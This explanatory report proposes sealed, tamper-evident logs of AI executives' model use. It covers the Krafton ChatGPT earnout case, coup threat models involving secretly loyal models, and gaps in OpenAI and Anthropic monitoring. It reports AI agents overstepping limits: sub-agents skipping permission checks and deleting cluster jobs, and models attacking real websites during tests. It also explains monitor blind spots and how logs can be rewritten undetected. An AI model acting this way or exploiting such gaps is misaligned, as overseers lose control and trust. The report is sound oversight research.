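# Sealed, tamper-evident logs of AI executives' model use, opened only on defined triggers

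## Why seal a record of what an AI company's executives ask its models?

A sealed log is a complete, encrypted record of how people use an AI model, which nobody reads until a condition set in advance is met. For the leaders of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), the log would record everything they ask the company's models and everything the models answer or do. Outsiders would hold the log, and it would be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checked it could detect later changes even if nothing had prevented them. The aim is to ensure that a chief executive who used the company's AI for serious wrongdoing, up to an attempt to seize political power, would leave evidence that others could find.

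As far as public sources show, no AI company has announced a log of this kind. But the problem it would address has already come up in court, in a dispute over a video game.

### The Krafton case

In October 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an "earnout" of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that the sequel, then due in August, would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, already thought the company had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

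Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) described what Kim did next in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a Delaware Court of Chancery decision. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him over the messaging service Slack that if Krafton fired the three for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and could face a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which also told him the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". At the chatbot's suggestion he formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal or else carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It included steps to frame the dispute as one about quality and fan trust, lock down the studio's publishing rights on Steam (the largest PC store for its games), prepare materials for a legal defence,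 and "log all communications".

Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It posted a message to fans falsely saying the founders were considering an invitation to return, kept Gill out of Steam, and sent all three termination letters on 1 July.

In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and that the reasons it gave at trial for the firings were pretexts. She reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. She left the question of money to a second phase, but the parties settled before she decided it. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds* reported that the plaintiff withdrew the suit on 30 June for an undisclosed sum. PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out* reported that all the studio's staff would receive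 bonuses and that Gill had resigned.

Kim, Krafton's CEO, admitted at trial that he had deleted specific, relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation of 2 June. The conversation about the no-deal scenario was also deleted, though others from around the same time survived, according to the transcripts reported in PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT*. Kim, who asked ChatGPT "dozens" of business questions every day, testified that he had deleted chats containing confidential information because he had learned that OpenAI could use them for training. Krafton had told the court that it "has not located the search histories", according to a filing quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT"*. A day before the transcripts came out, Krafton denied to PC Gamer that Kim had consulted ChatGPT on the matter at all.

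The plan came out anyway because Kim had told other people about it. He had sent Park a link to the chat and told her on Slack what the chatbot was answering, and he had passed the no-deal strategy to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. The judge saw those messages, but the conversations themselves would also have shown what Kim typed, how he described his aims, whether the chatbot warned him against the plan, and what else it proposed that he chose not to forward.

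The judge had enough evidence to see through the pretext, and the studio won. Ordinary litigation worked here because someone with a contract and a great deal of money at stake had grounds to sue, and because Kim needed colleagues to carry out the plan and wrote to them about it. The case is also a limited guide to AI companies, since Krafton makes games, the chatbot was another company's product, and the goal was a cheaper acquisition. It shows that a chief executive can plan a breach of contract with a chatbot and later delete some of the chats, for whatever reason, but it is not evidence that the heads of AI companies do the same.

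### What is different at a frontier AI company

Kim used a publicly available chatbot, but insiders at an AI company may have access to a more powerful model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Insiders may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models and so will generally assist with requests that a public model would refuse. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code, so they can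 act on an executive's request inside the company's systems, whereas Kim received only advice.

Kim could delete chats from his own account, but OpenAI's engineers did not work for him. At an AI company, the people who run the logs work for the chief executive. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, counts executives among the possible insider threats for much the same reason. Senior leaders, it argues, often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them. The report calls for tamper-proof logging, strict access controls and insider-threat programmes, among other protections. It cites Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents. None of these was an AI company, so the argument rests on how authority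 works in firms generally, not on any known case of an AI executive misusing a model. The report also considers junior engineers a risk, since those who train the models have access to the data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

Executives may also come to rely on AI instead of colleagues. In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. They observe that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or alert others. AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that check. They had in mind systems far more capable than those of the time, able to outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence. If they are right, a chief executive planning something illegitimate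 would have no colleague like Park or Yoon to message or send a strategy to. The planning and much of the execution would take place in exchanges with the model, and there might be no record other than a log of those exchanges.

### What the Forethought report recommends

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to log model use systematically and review it afterwards with the user's role and duties in view, though they do not propose sealing the log. They treat logging as one layer among several. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor use as it happens, but these layers work one conversation at a time, and much of what a would-be usurper needs looks innocent in any single session. Lobbying is legal, and finding a software vulnerability is the first step in patching it as well as in exploiting it, so a harmful pattern may show only across many sessions.

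They apply the same idea to AI research. Their main worry is a "secret loyalty," in which an executive has the next model trained to serve one person covertly while appearing to serve everyone. A request for help with such training can look just like a legitimate safety experiment, and a model that refused every request of this kind would be of little use to safety researchers. One of their suggestions is to permit ambiguous work by default, log it, and later check it carefully against the requester's official duties, with closer scrutiny for projects that use a lot of computing power.

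The recommendations are stricter for models without safeguards. Companies could confine access to interfaces that log and monitor use, require several people's permission, or avoid training such models. A footnote describes how the danger might arise when a leader with no thought of a coup asks a superintelligent helpful-only model how best to achieve some objective. The model responds that seizing power would achieve it and supplies a plan with plausible deniability built in. Because the leader's intention forms during that conversation, nobody could later reconstruct it from earlier emails or meetings.

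All of this has to apply to the company's leaders, who might already have permission to use a model without safeguards, or might demand it. Security, they write, must be "robust to even the most senior insiders". If a company keeps a powerful capability to itself, they want the company to save logs and transcripts and share them with several trusted parties, which could include the board, auditors, and legislators from more than one political party.

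The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. Technical staff constantly fine-tune models (train them further on new data) in ordinary research, and any such run could remove the safeguards. The paper says that defending against this needs more work. It also warns that reviewing a model's use after the fact helps much only when a wrongdoer needs many bad responses. Once AI systems run military hardware, a single bad response might be enough for catastrophe. This limitation is more serious for a sealed log than for the routine review the paper describes, because a sealed log may stay unopened for years.

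They also warn that logging "could expose a company to legal risk", for example if somebody subpoenas the logs and uses them as evidence. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, three lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, note in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the judge in the Krafton case quoted the chatbot's output at length and relied on it in finding the pretext. They caution that deleting such chats may compound the problem, and they advise companies to cover them with an appropriate retention policy. A cautious general counsel could easily conclude from the case that the company should keep fewer records, for less time.

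Davidson and colleagues see this as a problem of adoption, because a company is more likely to accept a safeguard, and to keep it under pressure, if it is less burdensome. Sealing would reduce one of the burdens, since no reviewer would be reading the chief executive's questions about unannounced products or merger talks. It would probably offer less protection against subpoenas, because a court that can order a company to produce an encrypted log may well be able to order somebody to unlock it.

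### The scheme in outline

A sealed log for executives would work in five steps.

1. Record. The company's servers capture every prompt, every answer and every action the model takes, such as running code or sending a file, together with the time and the account.
2. Encrypt. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. The system encrypts each entry at once, so that the staff who maintain the log cannot browse it.
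3. Lodge outside. A custodian, meaning the party that stores the encrypted log, keeps it beyond the company's reach. The company also gives an outside party a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes unpredictably if the data change at all. If an executive later has an entry rewritten, the log will no longer match the fingerprint.
4. Wait for a trigger. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that permits the opening of some or all of the log. Until one occurs, nobody reads anything.
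5. Open in part. A key holder, meaning a party with all or part of the key that decrypts the log, unlocks only the entries that the trigger covers. Before investigators see them, someone independent takes out whatever falls under legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice.

If Krafton had kept such a log and Kim had used a model on Krafton's own servers, the log would have recorded the 2 June conversation as it happened. The custodian would still have had a copy after Kim deleted the chat from his account. When the sellers sued in July, a judge's order could have served as the trigger, though it is debatable whether a contract dispute should ever count as one. The key holder would then have opened Kim's entries on Unknown Worlds from late May to the start of July. His dozens of other daily questions would have stayed sealed,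 which partly addresses the worry about confidentiality that he gave as his reason for deleting. His reason also wouldn't have mattered much to the court, because it would have had the entries.

Kim used an outside chatbot, so a log on Krafton's servers would have missed the exchange. An AI company's log would also miss an executive's conversations with a rival's model or with an unlogged copy of the company's own.

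The alternatives differ mainly in who reads the record and what an executive can do to it.

| Arrangement | Who reads it day to day | What an executive could do | When wrongdoing might surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | Nobody | Avoid leaving other traces | When a colleague talks or a stray message turns up |
| Ordinary company log | Staff with access | Have entries edited or deleted | When someone inside looks, or a court demands the log |
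| Live review | Human or AI reviewers | Put pressure on the reviewers, or overrule them | Possibly before any harm |
| Sealed log | Nobody | Try to stop new entries; altering old ones would show | After a trigger |

Live review is the only one of these that might stop a plan before anyone acts on it. But it requires a person or an AI system to read everything the chief executive asks, and employees who review those requests would be open to exactly the influence that Banerjee and Aarne describe. A sealed log gives no early warning, but it protects privacy and provides a record that is harder to corrupt. A company could do both, checking a few dangerous kinds of request live and sealing the complete record.

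The scheme as a whole is a proposal. Encryption and hashing are already in everyday use. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging internal use, allowing access to unsafeguarded models only through logged interfaces, and sharing transcripts with outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne also call for tamper-resistant logs. The scheme would also close the record to everyone until a trigger occurs, and separate the party that stores it from the party that can unlock it. These last two features are inferences about how the parts might fit together. The law does not require the scheme either. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of internal use, as Delaney and colleagues explain, but a developer can describe its safeguards in such a report without keeping a record of what its chief executive asked.

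## What do AI companies record of their own staff's model use today?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly described how they monitor AI used inside their own companies, OpenAI in March 2026 and Anthropic most fully in August. Both were mainly worried that a model might misbehave while working for an employee, and much less that an employee, or a chief executive, might misuse a model that does exactly as asked. That focus affects both what they collect and what they look for in it.

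A company logs model use when it records what people asked and what the model did, and monitors that use when a person or, more often, another AI model reads the record. A sealed log must be complete, but it stays unread until a trigger occurs. Nearly all the percentages that the companies have published are about monitoring, so they show how much gets read and only indirectly how much gets kept.

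### OpenAI

OpenAI says that its monitors review 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people see only what the monitors judge to be problematic. This traffic comes from AI agents (models that carry out a task step by step, using tools such as a command line) working on software for employees. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had covered tens of millions of these sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as a model scheming coherently. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

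This is impressive coverage for catching misbehaving coding agents, but it has little bearing on the conversations a sealed log is meant to preserve, because the figure excludes ordinary chat. An executive who asks a chatbot how to outmanoeuvre the board, or how to get out of an earnout, generates no coding traffic. OpenAI may well keep such conversations, but the 99.9% figure doesn't show whether it does, for how long, or who could delete them.

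The remaining 0.1% also matters more for this purpose than for OpenAI's. If the percentage counts sessions, 10,000 out of ten million go unread. Missing one session in a thousand does little harm when looking for a fault that occurs at random across many sessions, but a person with authority over the system might be able to choose which sessions go unread, and would presumably choose the ones that matter.

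The monitor checks for signs that the model is misaligned, meaning roughly that it is pursuing something other than what its users and developers intended. It might therefore flag nothing when an agent faithfully carries out an executive's improper instructions.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July and includes an appendix describing how the company monitors internal use. According to that description, much of which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the monitors cover "most internal users". A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read.

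| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output from the most common agent tools, where the model reasons at length | The model's output only | All |
| Other output with lengthy reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other traffic from software connected to the models, with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
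| All other traffic | Request and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor with the fullest coverage checks only the model's output, not what the employee typed. Anything it flags goes to a second monitor that checks both, and about half of the text that passes through agent tools reaches that second monitor at some point. Checking only the output first is a sensible way to save resources when looking for misbehavior by the model, but the employee's request is the most important part of the record if the employee is the one under suspicion.

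Ordinary conversation is monitored least, with the monitor reading 0.02% of exchanges, or one in 5,000. An executive who had 40 exchanges a day with the model could expect it to pick out about one every four months. The true rate may be lower, because Anthropic excludes some forms of non-coding use from this monitoring. thezvi also criticises the company for leaving out steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. thezvi objects that a model can plan or try to persuade its user without tools. Everything Krafton's chief executive got from ChatGPT was advice given without tools.

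Anthropic logs most, but not all, of the non-coding use that it leaves unmonitored. If its executives' chats are among the logged use, the company already has a record of them that nobody routinely reads, which is part of what a sealed log would provide. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the record is tamper-evident or that anyone outside the company holds a copy.

The monitors look for a model that deceives its user or seriously violates the user's intent, sabotages its task, weakens the company's security, or tries to make itself harder to observe. In most of these cases the user is the victim. The monitors also look for anything that contributes to eight routes to catastrophe, including some that a person trying to seize power might want, such as planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or undermining decisions within major governments.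 The monitors could therefore catch some misuse by people, but Anthropic's risk assessment concentrates on accidental misalignment. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty that an executive had trained into a model, as low and leaves it out of the main analysis.

The company's later publications have the same focus. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident, all of them actions by Claude, the company's model, that no one intended, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

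Worrying findings from the monitors go to employees. Anthropic's AI control researchers, who study how to keep AI systems in check, read about 50 of the most concerning sessions a week and escalate them if necessary. This probably works well enough for misbehavior by a model, but less well for misconduct by the researchers' own chief executive.

In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

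### What happened when records were missing

Anthropic has disclosed several failures in its own record-keeping, which help show what a sealed log would have to get right. In one case, the company was neither logging an employee's AI use nor covering it with automated monitoring. According to the cybersecurity blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. The company found out because one of them deleted many other jobs running on the cluster.

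Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but it acknowledged in August that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees", or all use of the most sensitive clusters. The published accounts do not explain why the company wasn't logging this employee, and nothing suggests that the person was an executive. Still, the case shows that an employee at a frontier company could direct powerful agents on sensitive systems without leaving the usual record.

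The second failure was much larger. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A single setting had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, which are notes the system makes when a conversation looks dangerous.

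Anthropic kept the conversations, but the record of alarms went missing and nobody fixed the problem for eleven months. During that time, in February 2026, the company published its first risk report without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The setting was meant only for the company's internal use. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff traffic carrying the same setting goes unblocked and unflagged by design. It also shows how an executive's log could fail without tampering. If a setting stops the system from making entries, there is nothing to alter, and the entries that do exist will pass inspection. A sealed log therefore needs to be complete as well as protected against later changes. Nobody reads a sealed log day to day, so a gap might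 last even longer than eleven months unless somebody regularly checks that entries are still arriving.

Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations only because it had kept the raw record. It had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its models, look for harmful biological content in every message a person sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The review may not have caught everything. By contrast, in the case of the deleted jobs, a much smaller question about a single agent remains open.

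A third episode also involved old transcripts. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real websites that they were never supposed to reach. The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

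That criticism of the monitoring seems fair, but it also supports keeping records that nobody reads at the time. The transcripts went unread for months, but they let the company find out what its models had done once it had a reason to look. In other cases too, the reason to look came from outside the monitoring system. The deleted jobs revealed the unmonitored agents, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that contractors had obtained a key giving them unauthorised access to its models.

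### Are executives covered?

Neither company's published account of its monitoring makes clear whether executives are covered, exempt or subject to different rules. Anthropic's phrase "most internal users" could include its chief executive or leave him out. The public version of its report omits some material, including certain weaknesses in the monitoring, so the full version might be more specific. Other frontier developers have disclosed less. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

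As of August 2026, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was not meant to withstand threats from sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders in May 2025, according to the changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments (Anthropic 2026). The standard is mainly about the theft of model weights, so the exclusion doesn't mean that the company leaves its leaders' conversations unlogged. But the company doesn't claim that its security would hold against sophisticated insiders, and a chief executive has more authority than almost any other insider.

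An older plan from Anthropic has a similar problem. In October 2024 the company published a non-binding list of security measures that included storing and analysing its main security logs centrally. It also proposed an Executive Risk Council, "sponsored by executive leadership", to oversee the security programme. This is a normal way to run corporate security, but it would leave executives in charge of the system that recorded them.

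The most promising sign is a goal that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activity in one place and have AI search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". On its face, this would cover a chief executive who had a model trained to be secretly loyal. It might not cover one who only asked a model for political advice, since that is hardly AI development. Anthropic plans to reach the goal by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. thezvi judges that the company is not close to achieving all its planned safeguards, and regards them as inadequate even if completed.

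Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this against the logs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's argument using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it made no redactions. Later agreements give embedded assessors more access, but letting an assessor see some of a company's records is still far short of giving a custodian a copy of all of them.

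### What the law requires

Four legal instruments in California, New York and the European Union deal with internal use or record-keeping. None requires a company to log its executives' ordinary queries, make its logs tamper-evident or deposit them with an outside party.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of those assessments, by default every three months, but they keep any underlying evidence themselves. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, and might not cover an executive who used a model to plan a quiet takeover. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident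 in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

SB 53 does contain one provision that accounts for possible misconduct by a company's leaders. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The legislature recognised that executives should not automatically see the evidence against them, which is also one of the main reasons for having someone else hold a sealed log. But the provision covers only what an employee notices and chooses to report.

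New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law on internal use, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a logging duty. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use them to keep those logs for at least six months. But "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and a general-purpose assistant does not become high-risk just because a chief executive uses it. The Act also leaves the logs with the companies rather than an outside custodian. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

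General-purpose models have separate rules, and companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. For the most capable models, signatories agree to assess serious risks, tell the EU's AI Office how each model is being used, including to develop other models, and keep their safety documentation for at least ten years. Their security must also account for threats from insiders. As with Anthropic's standard, the concern is mostly theft or sabotage of a model, which wouldn't include an executive logging in and asking it for help.

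The EU rules may not cover a company's best model. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act indicates that a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Anthropic disclosed in August that it has a model, known only as Model 2, that it plans to use only internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. The exemption might not apply if Model 2 helps to build Anthropic's products. It would be easier to argue for the exemption if a company kept a model solely for its leaders' private use, and that model's use would be the most important to record.

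## How can a log be built so that changes and gaps show?

A log can fail because somebody changes or deletes an entry, or because the system never makes the entry, as happened with Anthropic's unlogged employee and its missing classifier flags. In the 1990s, cryptographers found reliable ways to expose altered entries that take little computation. Entries that were never made are much harder to expose, because cryptography cannot protect a conversation that never reached the log.

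### Chaining the entries

A hash function produces the fingerprint that the company lodges outside. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however long the data is. If the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to recover the data from the hash or to find two different inputs with the same hash (a collision).

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

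h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the entry at position i, and h_(i−1) is the previous hash. The chain starts from an agreed value such as zero. Because each hash depends on the one before it, the latest hash, called the log head, depends on every entry so far.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of letters in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. A chief executive makes four queries, and somebody later changes the second to "How do I welcome two directors?", which has 25 letters.

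| Original entry | Letters | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise the board papers | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 2. How could I remove two directors? | 27 | 88 | 86 |
| 3. Draft a memo to staff | 17 | 33 | 19 |
| 4. Book a room for Friday | 18 | 49 | 51 |

The second hash was originally 7 × 23 + 27 = 188, which leaves 88. After the edit it is 186, which leaves 86, and the difference carries into every later hash. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will find the last three hashes wrong, even though only one entry changed.

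The toy function is easy to fool. An editor could have substituted "How should I thank two directors?", which also has 27 letters, without changing any hash. Two different inputs with the same hash are called a collision, and a chain's security depends on how well its hash function resists them. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that anyone who could build two different logs of equal length with the same head could also find a collision. If the two logs are compared step by step from the end backwards, at some step the inputs must differ while the outputs agree. Nobody is known to be able to find a collision for SHA-256.

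### Lodging the head outside

Somebody who controls the whole log can change it without leaving wrong hashes. In the example, they could edit the second query and replace the hashes 88, 33 and 49 with 86, 19 and 51, and the altered log would pass every check. They could also delete the fourth entry, and the shorter log, ending in 33, would pass too.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge both weaknesses in the audit log of *BioFirewall*, their screening system for AI-planned genome edits. The log's chain detects accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by someone with full control. They say the operator must publish the chain's head externally to catch such a rewrite, for instance in a store that a second party runs. Anyone checking whether entries were deleted from the end of the log also needs to know how many there should be.

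To anchor the log, the company sends the custodian a note at the end of the day that reads "four entries, head 49". The note reveals nothing about the queries, and nobody at the company can change the custodian's copy. If the log later ends in 51 or has only three entries, it will not match the note.

Tests support the value of the outside copy. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain that depends on a secret key exposed all 500 attempts to edit, delete, swap or forge entries. But the simulated attacker did not have the key, and an AI company normally would. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents and measures what each layer of protection adds. When a log of 10,000 events was attacked at ten positions, the chain alone exposed nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes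 to the final event because, in this design, each event carries only the hash of the one before, so no later event held the final event's hash. Committing to events in batches closed that gap.

Only anchoring exposed a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. Each version passes inspection on its own, so outsiders need to compare the heads they have received, or the company needs to publish each head where everyone sees the same one.

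Anchoring protects only the entries that existed when the company sent the head. The formal guarantee in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) likewise does not cover the deletion of entries made since the last checkpoint. An executive with 10,000 entries a year makes about 40 each working day, so daily anchoring would leave up to 40 entries that the company could change undetected, and hourly anchoring about five. The company could also delay sending a head, so someone outside the company has to notice when one is late.

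Frequent anchoring is affordable. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their heads on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of about $23 for 10,000 separate anchors. At that price, anchoring every one of the executive's entries would cost about $23 a year. They chose a blockchain because anyone can check it without agreeing in advance on whom to trust, but they acknowledge that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already have an agreed auditor. An executive log would have a custodian from the start, so it probably does not need a blockchain. Publishing the heads would still help if the custodian colluded with the company.

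### Proving one entry at a time

A plain hash chain is inefficient when investigators open only part of a log. To confirm that one entry belongs to the log, they have to recompute every later hash up to the head. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster by hashing entries in pairs.

In a log with four entries, the system hashes each entry, then hashes the results for entries 1 and 2 together and the results for entries 3 and 4 together. It then hashes those two results into a single head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any entry changes every hash above it.

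To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company supplies the entry, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The investigator hashes entry 2, combines the result with the hash of entry 1, combines that with the hash of entries 3 and 4, and checks that the final hash matches the anchored head. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof, so it needs about 14 hashes for an executive's 10,000 entries and about 20 for a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

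For a log of 80 million events, a proof that the log contains a particular event takes 3 kilobytes with the data structure in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), compared with 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain.

They also described how to prove that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing its entries, which is now commonly called a consistency proof. Suppose the custodian has the head from when the log held three entries and receives a new head for seven. The company sends four hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one for entry 3, one for entry 4, and one for entries 5 to 7 together. The custodian can rebuild the old head from the first two hashes and the new head from all four. If both match the heads it received, the first three entries have not changed.

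A custodian that holds the whole encrypted log could recompute everything, so these proofs are more useful to other outsiders, such as a director or an auditor, who may keep only the heads and want to check both the company and the custodian.

### Checking a log that stays sealed

Crosby and Wallach point out that if nobody examines a log, nobody can detect tampering with it. Outsiders can check a sealed log without reading its entries if the system encrypts each entry and then hashes the encrypted version. Schneier and Kelsey built their chain this way for that reason in their 1998 paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

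Hashing the original text instead of the encrypted entry would be riskier. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) notes that a hash does not keep easily guessed information confidential. Someone who suspected that the chief executive had asked "Should we merge with Acme?" could hash that sentence and look for a match. If the entries were encrypted before hashing, that person could not check the guess without the key.

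Outsiders could still learn something from the pattern of use. They could see a burst of 60 entries on the night before a board meeting, even if they couldn't read them, and they could tell long entries from short ones. Kao's evidence records are all the same size partly to avoid this sort of leak. A sealed log could pad its encrypted entries to standard lengths, which would take some extra storage.

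Investigators opening a few entries need keys for those entries and no others. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But anyone who obtains a batch key can read the whole batch, so selective access depends on the people who control the batch keys and the master secret. One safeguard is to split the master secret among several key holders.

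### Protecting old entries from a later break-in

Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might eventually take over. Their method changes the secret key after every entry.

1. Before logging begins, the machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it derives an encryption key from the current secret key and encrypts the entry.
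3. It adds the encrypted entry to the hash chain, then uses the secret key to compute a tag on the new hash. Nobody without that key can compute a valid tag.
4. It hashes the secret key to produce the next one and destroys the old one.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the attacker cannot recover the earlier keys needed to read the first 500 entries or forge replacements. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can recompute all the others from it. In an AI company, executives and the staff who answer to them must never have that starting key, because they could use it to forge the log from the first entry onwards.

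Bellare and Yee wrote up the same idea in 1998 and later treated it rigorously in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). Forward security means that losing today's key does not compromise yesterday's records.

This protection does not extend to entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine, because, as Schneier and Kelsey observe, the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. In a 2006 mailing-list message, reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey repeated that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". This limit matters more for a chief executive than for an ordinary intruder. An intruder arrives at some point and leaves the earlier record intact, but a chief executive may have authority over the logging machine from its first day.

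Schneier and Kelsey also say that a machine with a reliable connection to a safe place should send each entry there immediately. An AI company's servers are nearly always online, so sending every entry straight to the custodian is simpler and stronger. Changing keys would then mainly protect entries that accumulate during an outage.

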